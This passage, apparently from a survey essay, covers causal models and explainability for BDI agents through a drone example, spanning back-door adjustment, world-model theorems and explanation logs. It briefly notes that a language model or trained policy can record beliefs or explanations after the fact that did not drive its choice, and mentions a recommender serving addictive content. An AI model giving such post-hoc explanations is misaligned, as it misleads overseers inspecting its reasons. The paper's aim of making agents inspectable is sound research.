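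$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{ridge})) = \sum_{w} P(\text{success} \mid \text{ridge}, w)\,P(w) = 0.98 \times 0.7 + 0.40 \times 0.3 = 0.806.$$

This method, called back-door adjustment, gives the right answer here only if nothing besides the weather influenced both the pilots' choices and their results. If the better pilots preferred the ridge, the corrected figure would still be too high, and no one could detect the error from these logs. The method also needs some ridge flights in storms. The table has only 30, and with none the logs would provide no information about the 40 per cent.

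If the logs leave out the weather, they can give only a range for how often flights would succeed if the pilots always took the ridge. The pilots took the ridge and arrived on about 63 per cent of all days. On the 34 per cent of days when they went another way, a ridge flight might always have succeeded or always have failed. Always taking the ridge would therefore succeed on between about 63 and 97 per cent of days, and a longer log of the same kind would not narrow this range.

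In an experiment where a coin toss decided the route each morning, the weather could not influence the choice, and the success rate on the ridge would settle near 81 per cent. But about one in five of those ridge flights would fail, which is a good reason to learn what one can from the logs first.

Here the order of events shows the direction of influence, because the weather comes before the choice and the choice before the result. In other cases the direction is unknown. With the storm detector, for example, the data alone could not rule out that alarms cause storms. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the directions can be learned if, for every arrow in the causal graph, some intervention sets exactly one of the two variables it connects. Pressing the detector's test button meets this condition for the arrow between storm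 and alarm, because it sets only the alarm. The weather doesn't change when the button is pressed, so the storm must affect the alarm, provided that the two have no hidden common cause.

Zhao and colleagues focus mainly on causal relations that hold only in some circumstances, such as pushing a door, which opens it only if it is unlocked. Their agent sorts situations into groups, learns a causal graph for each group, and earns a reward for exploring where it is least sure which arrows exist. They tested it in six settings of a simulated environment called Chemical. Checking possible arrows by intervention raised the accuracy of its predictions in unfamiliar states from 48 to 63 per cent in one setting. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points or less in four others and fell slightly in the sixth. Such checks would be harder for a drone because, although it can press a test button, it cannot create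 a storm.

Even unlimited experiments cannot answer some questions about single flights. Suppose the ridge and valley routes each succeed on half of all days. It may be that every day suits exactly one route, or that every day suits either both or neither. After a failed ridge flight, the valley would have worked in the first case and failed in the second. Experiments that fly one route a day cannot tell these cases apart. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes the general point that the probabilities of each action's results do not determine what would have happened under another action on the same occasion. Working that out requires the equations and background conditions of a structural causal model, which must come partly from assumptions. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause depends on the same equations.

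### Variables that match the belief base

So far the data have come with variables such as "storm" and "route", but a camera supplies only pixels. Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to find variables in raw data that capture its causal structure.

A badly chosen variable has no stable effect. Suppose a network learns a single variable for "bad weather" that covers both storms and fog. Ridge flights succeed 40 per cent of the time in storms and 90 per cent of the time in fog. If storms and fog are equally common, ridge flights succeed 65 per cent of the time in bad weather. In a season when four out of five bad days are stormy, they succeed only 50 per cent of the time, although storms and fog are no more dangerous than before.

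Even a well-chosen variable has to be named before it can be used in a belief base. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can identify the groups of situations that have different causal graphs, but only up to relabelling. One group may contain exactly the situations in which the door is locked, but the agent has nothing that links that group to the word "locked". Someone has to compare the variable with labelled examples and decide, for instance, that *storm(ridge)* will mean "variable 7 is above 0.6". If variable 7 also responds to dusk, then dusk can change the agent's belief about the storm. After retraining, a different variable may be the closest match for *storm(ridge)*.

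A safer approach is to start with the terms in the belief base, train a detector for each one on labelled pictures, and learn the causal model over the detectors' outputs. A person can then understand what each variable means. But the vocabulary may lack a term for something that matters, such as wind, if nobody thought to include it.

### Causal models inside BDI agents

A BDI agent can also reason with a causal model that a programmer wrote. Faccin and Nunes, in *Raciocínio Causal em Agentes BDI*, give the example of someone who comes home to a puddle under a leaking ceiling. A sensible person first puts a bucket under the leak so that the puddle doesn't grow. They then find out whether the cause is a broken tile or a leaking pipe, because otherwise they would have to keep emptying the bucket.

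In *Modelling and Reasoning about Remediation Actions in BDI Agents* (2017), Faccin and Nunes build this strategy into the BDI cycle. For each effect, the programmer lists the facts that can cause it and marks them as mandatory, optional or alternative. When the agent has the goal of removing an effect, it picks a plan that fits its resource limits, which may treat only the effect. The option generation function then looks up the possible causes. If the belief base doesn't show whether a cause is present, the agent adopts the goal of finding out. It then adopts the goal of removing each cause that is present, and counts the problem as solved only when the effect and its causes are all gone.

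A person can therefore read the causal reasons for the agent's goals. For example, it wants to mend the tile because the broken tile causes the leak. Faccin and Nunes used this approach to rebuild an existing system for defending a computer network. *Remediating critical cause-effect situations with an extended BDI architecture* (2018) reports that this took less development work with no loss of performance. This shows that the mechanism is reusable, but the test did not involve learning the causal relationships. An agent that learned them from raw associations could mistake a correlation for a cause. If wet umbrellas stand in the hall whenever the roof leaks, it might try to stop the leak by drying the umbrellas.

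Other BDI agents do learn or update part of this knowledge. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents Updating Action Descriptions and Plans*, Stringer, Dixon and colleagues describe an agent that tracks how its actions perform, learns new descriptions of their effects when the old ones become inaccurate, and repairs the affected plans. In *B2DI*, Carrera and Iglesias use linked Bayesian networks to update several agents' certainty in their beliefs. They call this causal belief updating, although the arrows in such networks need not represent causes.

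A BDI agent that learns from its own history has an advantage over one that learns from the pilots' logs. Only its beliefs, its current intentions and perhaps a random draw determine which plan it adopts. If it stores its beliefs and intentions with every outcome, it can remove the confounding by adjusting for them, whatever else affects the result. For a policy that acts directly on camera images, the adjustment would have to cover the whole image, which is hardly practical. But the drone would still need to make some choices at random, as Singh and colleagues' agents do, to collect any data on ridge flights made while it believed *storm(ridge)*.

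### Learning a model for assigning blame

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, learn a probabilistic model from records of decisions and use it to calculate blame. They take the definition of blame from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. For a bad outcome, let $\delta$ be how much more probable action $a$ makes it than an alternative $a'$ would, or 0 if $a$ does not make it more probable. If $c$ is the expected cost of an action, the blame for choosing $a$ over $a'$ is

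$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max\big(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\big)}{N}.$$

An agent is less to blame if the alternative would have cost it much more. The larger $N$ is, the less costs matter. The overall blame for $a$ is the highest blame it gets relative to any alternative.

Confounding can reverse a judgement of blame. Leaving costs aside, a drone that always takes the ridge fails 19.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the valley, so its blame for a failure is 0.094. The success rates in the pilots' logs give a failure rate of under 5 per cent for the ridge, so someone who used them would conclude that the drone deserves no blame.

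Hammond and Belle avoid this with back-door adjustment. They assume that the recorded context includes every direct cause of the decision. They don't try to discover the causal structure, and they require every record to use the same variables. Their model is a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, which is a circuit whose logical constraints exclude impossible combinations of values. Training fits the probabilities of the remaining combinations. In one experiment, only 180 of more than eight million combinations remained, which made the calculation much faster.

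The first experiment used artificial data based on a published decision model for lung cancer. The system recovered the recommended strategy well. If a patient had only one test and then got the wrong treatment, the system assigned a blame of 0.013 for choosing a CT scan and 0.000 for choosing a surgical examination, which is more accurate.

The second used records of more than 1,000 people playing a management game. Without a given utility function, the system can infer one by assuming that people choose options in proportion to their expected utility. The records gave this assumption little support, because players showed no clear tendency to favour the strategies that left them happier. Hammond and Belle suggest that the players' self-reported strategies may have had little effect on the results.

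For the third, they ran a small survey about runaway trains. In each of 30 situations, people chose whether to do nothing, flip a switch, push someone onto the track or jump in front of the train. The trained model gave the highest probability to the majority's choice in every situation. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, the model assigned someone who flipped the switch no blame for the five deaths when the only alternative considered was doing nothing. When all the options were considered, the blame was 0.307, because jumping would have saved everyone else.

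These scores seem reasonable, but Hammond and Belle compared them only with their own expectations. The survey asked people what they would do, but not whom they would blame. The causal assumption is least secure in the game, where a skilled player may both choose better strategies and carry them out better.

### Agents that adapt to many changes

One can also start from an agent that performs well and ask what it must have learned. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, which affects its utility but not its environment. The best choice depends on the probabilities of the environment's states. The experimenter then intervenes on the environment's variables and tells the agent what changed, but does not let it retrain.

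We can use the earlier payoffs (10 for the ridge, 5 for the valley and −100 for a crash, which happens whenever the drone takes the ridge in a storm) to infer from the agent's choices what it has learned. If the drone has to choose before it sees the sky, the ridge is better only if the probability of a storm is below 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. We tell the drone that, with probability $m$, someone will clear the sky over the ridge, and that otherwise the weather will stay as it is. As we raise $m$, the drone switches from the valley to the ridge at 0.773. If $q$ is the usual probability of a storm, then $(1 - 0.773)\,q$ must equal 1/22, so $q$ is 0.2. To find out whether humidity affects storms, we can change the humidity and see whether the switching point moves.

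Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. If an agent chooses optimally after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, its choices still determine an approximate model. The errors in that model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after such interventions. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, they measured how the error in the recovered model depended on the shortfall.

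So if the data do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts to every such change, because the model could then be recovered from the agent. For example, no method can guarantee this for a drone trained only on the pilots' logs, without weather data.

The assumption about the agent is very strong, since the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable, including those it cannot observe. A drone that does well in two or three new seasons may have learned much less of the causal model. The theorems also exclude decisions that change the environment, as most of a drone's moves do, although Richens and Everitt expect that the theorems could be extended to such decisions.

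### Recovering a world model from choices between goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow actions to change the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes. The agent gets new goals rather than a new environment. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a set of alternative sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

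We can use such an agent's choices to estimate the probability that a ridge flight in a storm arrives. We give the drone a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a left button and then arriving on at most $k$ of its next 20 ridge flights in storms, or by pressing a right button and then arriving on more than $k$ of them. If the true probability is 0.4, the drone will arrive more than 7 times with probability 0.58, so for $k = 7$ a good agent presses the right button. It will arrive at most 8 times with probability 0.60, so for $k = 8$ it presses the left one. The switch at 8 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.4, and we only need to see which button the drone presses. A failed flight has to mean that the drone turns back, because an unrecoverable crash would violate the assumption that it can reach every state from every other.

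The error in the estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The example has depth 41, counting the button and two steps for each flight, so the error for a perfect agent is at most 0.11. With 200 flights it is at most 0.035, and it is still below 0.05 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot if it can pursue very long goals. The bound is less informative about rare events. For a result with a probability of one in a thousand, it allows an error of about 0.002 even with 200 flights. A drone might therefore meet the assumption without having learned that a rare kind of failure exists.

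Depth is essential, since Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results may have learned nothing about the transition probabilities.

Their experiment trained agents on random trajectories of different lengths in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still worked because the agents performed well on average, but it is not yet clear whether this holds in larger environments.

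The result qualifies the earlier description of model-free agents as systems that never learn to predict the effects of their actions. If such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its policy contains those predictions, even if it wasn't trained to make them. A policy for a single goal contains far less information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reports that an optimal policy for one reward carries $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions per state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model of the environment has 2,000 transition probabilities.

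### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. For random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. For 200 flights, a true probability of 0.4 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.037 to 0.052.

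Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, much simpler goals are enough. One such goal is that either the next 11 ridge flights in a storm all arrive or the next 20 all fail. An optimal drone goes for the 11 arrivals, but if the first option were 12 arrivals, it would go for the 20 failures. Together, these two choices place the probability of arrival between about 0.398 and 0.412. However, even an optimal agent would achieve the first of these goals only about once in 24,000 attempts, so nobody could realistically confirm by watching an agent that it is close to optimal at such goals.

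The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states, even if the agent cannot see them. A drone without a camera could achieve the goal about storms without noticing. After pressing the button, it could do as well as possible by moving at random, since nothing limits the time it takes. It only needs to know which of two totals is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the drone observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and how much one could then recover is an open question.

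Nayebi approaches hidden states through memory, with a theorem that generalises the following calculation. Suppose the drone's camera shows the same picture on two flights, but on one of them the controller had warned of a storm over the ridge. A ridge flight would succeed with probability 0.98 without the warning and 0.4 with it. The drone must bet on whether a ridge flight would succeed. If it has not kept the warning in memory, it has to bet the same way in both cases. Betting on success is right when there was no warning. When there was one, that bet wins with probability 0.4, whereas betting on failure would win with probability 0.6, so the drone loses one third of what it could have achieved. A drone whose average loss over the two cases is below one sixth must have stored something that distinguishes them.

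Such bets reveal only which result the drone considers more likely. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by letting the drone choose between betting on the flight and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the flight to a 35 per cent lottery but not to a 45 per cent one, its choices imply a probability of about 0.4. This method works with hidden states and requires the drone to perform well only on average.

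Nayebi also proves an average version of the 2025 theorem for fully observed environments, which is closer to how people evaluate real systems. But its error bound contains a term proportional to the average loss, and this term does not shrink as the goals get longer. In Richens and colleagues' version, longer goals can make the error arbitrarily small.

### From a recoverable model to a readable one

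The 2025 theorem covers what the agent's actions do, but not how simultaneous features of the environment affect one another. Suppose each state records whether there is a storm and whether there is static on the drone's radio in the same minute. To plan, the drone needs only the probability of each combination in the next minute, given the current combination and its action. Almost any such set of probabilities is equally consistent with storms causing static and with static causing storms. The drone can therefore act optimally for every goal without learning which is true.

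The difference would matter if a technician fitted a filter that removed the static, because a drone that had the causal direction wrong would expect the storms to stop. Fitting the filter is the kind of intervention the 2024 theorem covers, so adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent observes the complete state, which rules out the unrecorded weather that made the pilots' logs misleading.

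Recovering the transition probabilities produces a table, which would be enormous for a realistic drone. Ten legs, each clear or stormy, and ten positions give 10,240 states. With three actions, the table has about 315 million probabilities, each of which takes several questions to estimate. The person recovering them also has to supply the list of states. If the states are camera images, none of them is labelled *storm(ridge)*, and that label can't be obtained from the table.

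The recovered probabilities also approximate how the environment behaves, not what the drone believes. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if one assumed that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. The result would be closer to a belief, but this approach assumes in advance that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it. Their theorem, as they acknowledge, shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. For example, the table may correctly give a ridge flight in a storm a 40 per cent chance of arriving, even if the drone took the valley because the light was dim.

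## What an agent must record for its reasons to be inspected

Recovering transition probabilities from a trained policy takes many queries and still does not explain why the drone took the valley. A BDI agent's interpreter already handles beliefs, goals and plans as separate items, so it can log each one as it uses it. Tools that explain such agents work from this log, so they can explain only what it contains.

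### From an action back to a goal

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, extended the interpreter for Jason agents on JaCaMo, a platform for building multi-agent systems. It now logs each new percept, each belief the agent adds or removes and where the belief came from, each goal, the plan selected for it, the resulting intention, and the start and outcome of each action that affects the environment. Every intention has a number, which ties these events together. If someone asks why the drone flew to the valley, the tool traces the answer back in three steps:

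1. It looks up which intention the flight belonged to, say number 7.
2. It finds the event that created intention 7, which names the plan (the valley route) and the goal (to reach the destination).
3. It finds the event that created this goal, which states where the goal came from, such as a message from the controller.

The storm does not appear in this chain. In Yan and colleagues' rules, a goal explains an intention, but no rule leads from the intention to the beliefs that satisfied the plan's context condition. Their framework allows richer rules, and they mention one that would cite a belief, but the prototype doesn't include it. To find the storm, a person has to read the detailed log around the time the drone selected its plan.

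The detailed log can help explain a fault that the ordinary console output does not. In one example, a household robot orders beer again after the supermarket has delivered it. The console output shows only the repeated deliveries. The log shows that the robot selected its plan for an empty fridge, so it must have lacked the belief that beer was available. Yan and colleagues had planted this fault by removing the line that updates the belief. The log contains evidence of the fault, but they have not yet tested whether other people would find it.

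### One detour for three readers

A developer, a software architect and a member of the ground crew need different answers. Yan and colleagues therefore define three levels of explanation, each with its own set of events. Mapping rules combine events at one level into an event at the level above. For instance, selecting a plan and creating an intention at the lowest level become a single "new intention" at the middle one. Applied to the drone, the three levels might look like this:

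| Level | Reader | Account of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | The detector delivered the percept *storm(ridge)*. The interpreter added the belief *storm(ridge)* with the source "percept", created the goal *at(destination)*, selected the plan *valley_route*, whose condition *not storm(valley)* held, created intention 7 and triggered the action *fly(valley)*. |
| Design | Software architect | The drone acquired the belief *storm(ridge)* from its detector and the goal *at(destination)* from the controller. It formed intention 7 to achieve the goal by *valley_route*, and flew to the valley to carry out that intention. |
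| Domain | Ground crew | The drone took the valley because there was a storm over the ridge. |

The prototype produces only the first two levels. The third requires someone to decide, for each application, which events matter to its users and which of those events explain others.

The domain-level sentence is the easiest to read, but it states a belief as a fact. A crew member can't tell from it that the drone relied on a detector that is sometimes wrong. "Because its detector reported a storm" would be just as easy to understand and would avoid this problem.

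### The routes it did not take

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) adds preferences to the explanations an agent gives for its actions. It draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues that people explain their actions by citing their desires, their beliefs and their *valuings*, his term for what they like or dislike about an action or its outcome.

Their method represents the agent's plans as a tree in which goals branch into steps or alternatives and end in actions. Wherever the agent chose between alternatives, the explanation states the condition that made the chosen option available, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preference for the chosen option over any others that remained. If the drone also had a safe but longer route along the coast, its explanation would be "There was no storm over the valley, there was a storm over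 the ridge, and I prefer the valley to the coast because it is shorter." If the drone had tried the ridge first and turned back, the explanation would include the failed attempt.

This adds the storm and the coast, which the chain from action to goal leaves out. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) likewise argue in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that an agent should state the alternatives it considered. They also want it to report how events differed from its plan and how it adapted.

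In the first of two surveys by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of how an agent chose where to get coffee. They preferred the one that combined beliefs with preferences and the one that compared the options concretely, as in "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". The vague statement that this was the best coffee available came last in two of the three groups. In the second survey, about a software assistant, people preferred explanations that contained beliefs, desires and preferences, and preferences mattered most. They did not prefer explanations that added how one action prepared for another. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with only one factor are too short.

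### Questions that locate a disagreement

A person who asks why the drone took the valley often has a different picture of what it believed or how its program works. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) presents a method for finding the difference. Each participant in the dialogue has a model of the agent's beliefs, percepts, selected plan and action at every step. One asks why an action did or did not happen. The other explains an action by the plan that triggered it, a plan by the beliefs that made it applicable, and a belief by the percept or earlier plan that produced it.

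Suppose an operator expected the drone to take the ridge, and the ridge plan requires the belief *clear(ridge)*. When the drone names the valley plan, the operator replies that the ridge plan should have run. The drone asks why, and the operator says it believed *clear(ridge)*. The drone denies this and, when asked for the reason, cites the percept that removed the belief. This shows that they disagree about what the drone perceived. In other cases, the dialogue might reveal that the operator didn't know about the valley plan or had the two plans' priorities reversed.

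The method can therefore explain why the agent did *not* do something, which Yan and colleagues' prototype cannot. But the agent must keep a history of its full state. Dennis and Oren developed the method for a deliberately simple language without separate goals, and they expect presenting the dialogue clearly for richer languages to take considerable work.

### When a readable trace does not help

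A readable log may still be too long for anyone to use. If each cycle adds seven entries and the drone runs one cycle a second, a ten-minute flight produces 4,200 entries. Summaries are shorter but can be too vague, like the statement about the best coffee.

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens explanations by answering questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?" The answer can leave out reasons that apply equally to both actions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to use the coffee machine in the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including why it chose the kitchen over the shop. Explaining why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's takes only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. In 1,000 randomly generated plan trees, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing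 once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

*ExPlan* gives a reason to expect such answers to help. People ask these questions because they see only part of the agent's internal state, so they mainly need to know the conditions that explain why the agent did something other than what they expected.

Winikoff tested this with people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. After removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, Winikoff analysed 104 responses, about 35 per group.

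| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust, on a five-point scale | Higher for the robot (3.5 against 3.0) and the drone (3.67 against 3.17) |
| Which explanation people preferred | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no clear preference in two |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |
| Feeling of understanding the system | Higher in one of six scenarios |
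| Perceived quality and level of detail | No significant difference |

The result for understanding is weak because, even if the type of explanation made no difference, at least one of six independent comparisons would look this strong more than one time in five.

Surprisingly, in two scenarios the third group, who had received no explanation, were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read a full one. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations can also fail to answer the reader's question if they address an alternative that the reader never considered. In one scenario, the robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff therefore recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

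Trust, however, is the wrong measure of whether people can inspect an agent's reasons. The systems in the study behaved as they should, so greater trust was appropriate, but an explanation that raised trust in a faulty drone just as much would do harm. Sado and colleagues cite research by Hase and Bansal, who found that explanations people considered good did not necessarily help them predict a system's behaviour. A 2021 study of autonomous driving by Omeiza and others, which Winikoff describes, came closer to testing inspection. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they made people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. A more direct test would give people logs of drone flights with known faults and count how many faults they find.

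The objection is a good reason not to show everyone the whole log, but a tool can still store the complete record and select from it when someone asks a question. *Human-agent Explainability* proposes a similar filter between simulated delivery drones and the people watching them. However, a filter can hide a fault, as when Winikoff's method omits the conditions for earlier actions because it assumes that everything before the action in question went as the person expected. An inspector who asks about an incorrect action may therefore miss the earlier mistake that led to it, and needs a way to get from the short answer to the full record.

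### "Because the detector said so"

Every version of the conversation eventually reaches the drone's belief in a storm, which the drone can explain only by answering, "I believed there was a storm because the detector said so." Yan and colleagues' rules provide no further explanation for a new belief, although the log records its source. Dennis and Oren end the questioning at the percept because percepts come from outside the BDI system.

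An explanation can reasonably stop at the percept if the percept comes from a thermometer. A trained storm detector, however, does much of the interpretation before it produces a percept. Its output may be the same whether it responded to storm clouds or to dim light, so the drone's explanation would be the same too. An inspector could follow every step from *storm(ridge)* to the drone's choice of the valley and still not know whether the drone would recognise a storm in bright light.

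*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that reduces this gap. It restricts learned components to narrow functions, such as classifying images, while a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions. All information goes to a "Central Executive", which consists of the agent and a separate explainer. Other components may communicate directly with each other only if they also send the executive the same information. The explainer can then store the raw sensor data with the belief the agent derived from it.

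In their example, a rover inspecting a nuclear waste store turns away from a waypoint because it believes there is an obstacle ahead. When the operator asks why, the rover can cite the obstacle and show the image. The drone could attach its picture of the ridge in the same way. If the picture shows a clear sky, the operator knows that the drone's belief was false.

The picture does not show why the detector gave its answer. If there was a storm at dusk, the operator will see the clouds and agree with the drone, even if the detector responded only to the light. Showing the operator the data also works only when a person can judge it, and few operators could check a radar signal by eye.

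Keeping the detector narrow helps more here because engineers can test it separately, for instance on darkened pictures of clear skies. A policy that turns images directly into routes has no separate storm output to test. But an agent with a narrow detector can learn less. Luckcuck and colleagues think their design would also suit agents that learn new plans, provided both the agent and the explainer can access those plans. The design should work for JILDT's learned context conditions, which a person can read, but it would help less with Bosello and Ricci's soft plans, whose steps exist only as numerical estimates.

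The explainer could also answer questions such as "why can't you go there?" by having the agent try out the instruction without moving and report what prevented it. An inspector could use this to check that the rover refuses to go too close to a waste drum. This check tests the agent's rules given its current beliefs but doesn't test whether those beliefs are true. Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate the design with worked examples but have not yet built it.

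The drone could also state how reliable the detector is. In the earlier model of the detector, an alarm means a storm 69 per cent of the time. The operator can use this figure to judge how far to trust the drone's answer, though it does not explain any particular alarm. The drone can report such a figure only if someone has measured it and the log records which detector produced the belief.

### Whose goal was it?

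The record also has to contain the agent's goals. Lorini treats an explanation as a belief about what actually caused something, and distinguishes explaining others, which requires a model of their minds, from explaining oneself, which requires access to one's own goals and other attitudes. Suppose Rob, the assistant that wants Ann to stop driving to work, tells her that it isn't too hot outside, and she asks why it mentioned this. To answer sincerely that it wants her to take the bike, Rob must be able to look up that goal. Without access to the goal, it could give the same answer only by guessing from its own behaviour, as an outsider would.

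*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) shows how hard it is to infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour alone. It builds on a method that uses observations of an agent to estimate how likely the agent is, in each situation, to go on to achieve a given outcome. This probability is treated as the strength of the agent's intention. But a high value can mean that the agent is trying hard or that the outcome is easy to reach, so Montese also calculates the highest value the agent could attain. If the drone visits the ridge on 30 per cent of its flights and could do no better, it may be trying as hard as it can. If it could visit on 95 per cent but still visits on only 30, it probably has other priorities. An inspector can read the drone's intention directly from an explicit goal, if the drone really acts on that goal.

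Montese also points out that methods for explaining an agent's behavior by its purposes usually assume that it pursues one goal, or pick out the most likely ones. The drone reached its destination by taking the detour, but gave up its visit to the ridge. A record that mentions only the first goal would omit the abandoned visit.

### The contents of the record

An inspectable reason consists of a belief, a goal and a causal expectation, but the drone needs to record somewhat more than these. The table shows which requirements the sources support and which are inferred here from the drone's case.

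| What to record | Entry for the detour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The belief and its source | *storm(ridge)*, from the detector, with the picture | Yan and colleagues log the source; Luckcuck and colleagues keep the sensor data |
| The belief's uncertainty | A score of 0.92, with the version of the detector and its measured reliability | Inferred |
| The goal served and any goal given up | Reach the destination; give up the ridge visit | Yan and colleagues, Winikoff and colleagues, and Lorini for the goal served; Montese for priorities |
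| The expected causal effect | A ridge flight in a storm will probably fail; a valley flight will probably arrive | Partly inferred |
| The alternatives rejected, with reasons | The ridge because of the storm; the coast because it is longer | Winikoff and colleagues; Sado and colleagues |
| The information that the decision process used | The entries that the drone consulted when it chose the valley | Inferred |

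The drone needs to store the score and the detector's version because the entry *storm(ridge)* alone shows neither how close the drone came to taking the ridge nor which network produced the belief.

Expected effects are only partly an inference, because Winikoff and colleagues' trees already specify what each action requires and achieves. The trees allow for actions that fail, but they don't include how likely failure is. Sado and colleagues describe an interface that shows an operator the robot's projections of future states, which is closer to what the drone needs. If the drone records that ridge flights in storms succeed 40 per cent of the time, an inspector can compare the figure with later flights and correct it. The inspector can't do this with a context condition that only forbids such flights. In the second survey, people did not prefer explanations that described how one action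 prepared for another, so the drone may need to store some of this information without including it in every answer.

The last requirement is the hardest to check by reading the log. A Jason agent selects plans by consulting its belief base, and the logger records changes to that same belief base, so the log is directly connected to the choice. The connection is looser when a trained policy or a language model chooses the route. Montese asks how language models inside an agent affect the reliability of its explanations, and whether reliable explanations are always possible. A drone whose policy has already chosen the valley could fill in every other row of the table afterwards, and each entry could be true. To test whether the recorded belief affected the choice, an inspector would still have to delete *storm(ridge)* before the drone chooses and see whether the route changes.

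## Testing whether beliefs and intentions drive a trained agent's actions

An inspector can delete the belief *storm(ridge)* only from a drone that stores it. A policy trained on camera images may have no such entry, and a language model can write down a belief that has no effect on its next action. To test whether such a system took the valley route because of the storm, the inspector has to change the system's surroundings, prompt, written reasoning or internal activity, and check whether the route changes as expected under that explanation.

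### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues' subjective definition of intention requires the agent's own causal model and utilities, which nobody can look up in a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition that needs neither. It treats the agent as a function $\Gamma$, called a policy oracle, that returns a policy for each version of its environment. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. It behaviourally intends the outcomes of the variables $Y$ in the settings $W$ if guaranteeing those outcomes changes its policy,

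$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma\big(M_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big),$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings has this effect.

Suppose a drone carries medicine to a clinic. Engineers arrange for a van to deliver the same medicine whatever the drone does, and they give the drone this information. If it now stays at the base, it was flying to get the medicine delivered. If it flies anyway, the delivery was not a sufficient reason for the flight. The test doesn't show why the drone chose its route, because a drone that avoids storms and one that avoids dim light would both stay at the base.

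Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree for an agent that meets two conditions. It must choose an optimal policy after every intervention, and it must choose one policy over another only if that policy has a strictly higher expected utility. If such an agent switches policy once the outcome is certain, the alternative must have become at least as good, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if the alternative becomes just as good, the old policy no longer has the strict advantage the agent needs to keep it. The recommender that shows everyone addictive content breaks the second condition, because showing people what they like would give it just as much utility.

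No real system chooses optimally after every intervention, but Ward and colleagues argue that their definition of intention still applies approximately to systems that adapt well. They cite Richens and Everitt's theorem that such systems encode an approximate causal model. However, a trained network usually has fixed weights, so an experimenter can see that its output changed but not that it adopted a new policy. If a changed output were enough, a thermostat that turns off the heating when the sun warms the room would count as intending to warm it. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

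### A coin, an ambulance and a banana

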